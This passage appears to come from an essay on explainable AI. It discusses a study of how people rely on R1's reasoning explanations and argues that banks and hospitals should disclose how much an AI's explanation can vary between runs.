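| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
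| Full reasoning | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Both sides | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a short one. Some of those percentages could come from as few as 13 judgements, so the low figure for two-sided arguments may be due to chance. The two-sided version helped most among people who could partly follow the problem (the middle column). For those who could not solve it, the full reasoning did slightly better on both measures, although the article recommends two-sided explanations for everyone who is unsure. If conflicting explanations work similarly, a loan officer who can weigh them has more to gain than an applicant who cannot.

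The ratings in the last column of the first table are evidence against the chain from understanding to trust. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, scored highest, and R1's own reasoning scored lowest. Participants' feeling of having understood was also no guide to how well they judged the answers. When they called R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly; when they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This comparison is not a clean experiment, because wrong answers probably came with worse reasoning.

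Palod and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that bear more closely on disclosure. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. If that carries over, an explainer that shows only the stable part of its output removes a clue that people use. Bo and colleagues found that several ways of discouraging blind reliance reduced it but did not make reliance more appropriate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. A warning about an explanation could therefore easily lower a and b together, and an experiment that measures only average trust would not detect this.

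### Disclosure when trust falls

There is a good case for telling applicants that an explanation can vary, even if this makes them trust the bank less. An applicant may act on the explanation, for example by saving another 1,500 because savings happened to come second in that run, and is the one harmed if savings were the wrong thing to fix. Without the warning, only the bank knows that another run could have named loans. Preserving trust that would disappear if applicants asked for the explanation twice is also a poor reason to leave the warning out, particularly when the bank could choose which run to send.

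The harm done by lower trust depends on what the reader has to decide. A refusal takes effect whether or not the applicant trusts the explanation, so doubt does little harm and may prompt a useful question. A doctor who distrusts a correct diagnosis because its explanation varies may harm a patient. Hospitals should therefore test how the form of disclosure affects doctors' decisions, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, before adopting it on principle.

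A more practical objection is that telling users how far an explanation can vary may overload them. Most applicants have never heard of a standard error, and Sokol and Flach themselves want explanations to be as short as possible. In the study by Newen and colleagues, 5% of those who saw the map said they were considerably confused by its background colours, which estimated the uncertainty of unseen data. The researchers concluded that designers should show the minimum needed. A standard line such as "explanations may vary" would be short enough, but it would appear on every letter, so applicants would learn nothing from it about their own cases.

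This objection counts much more against showing intervals to lay readers than against disclosing variation at all. A bank can tell the applicant about any variation that could change what he or she does next, and keep smaller changes, such as one in the third decimal place, in the record for an auditor, along with the seeds, ranges and repeated runs. If the bank leaves out a reason because it could not rank it, adding a sentence such as "Loans and savings also counted against you, but we could not establish which mattered more" keeps the omission from misleading the applicant.
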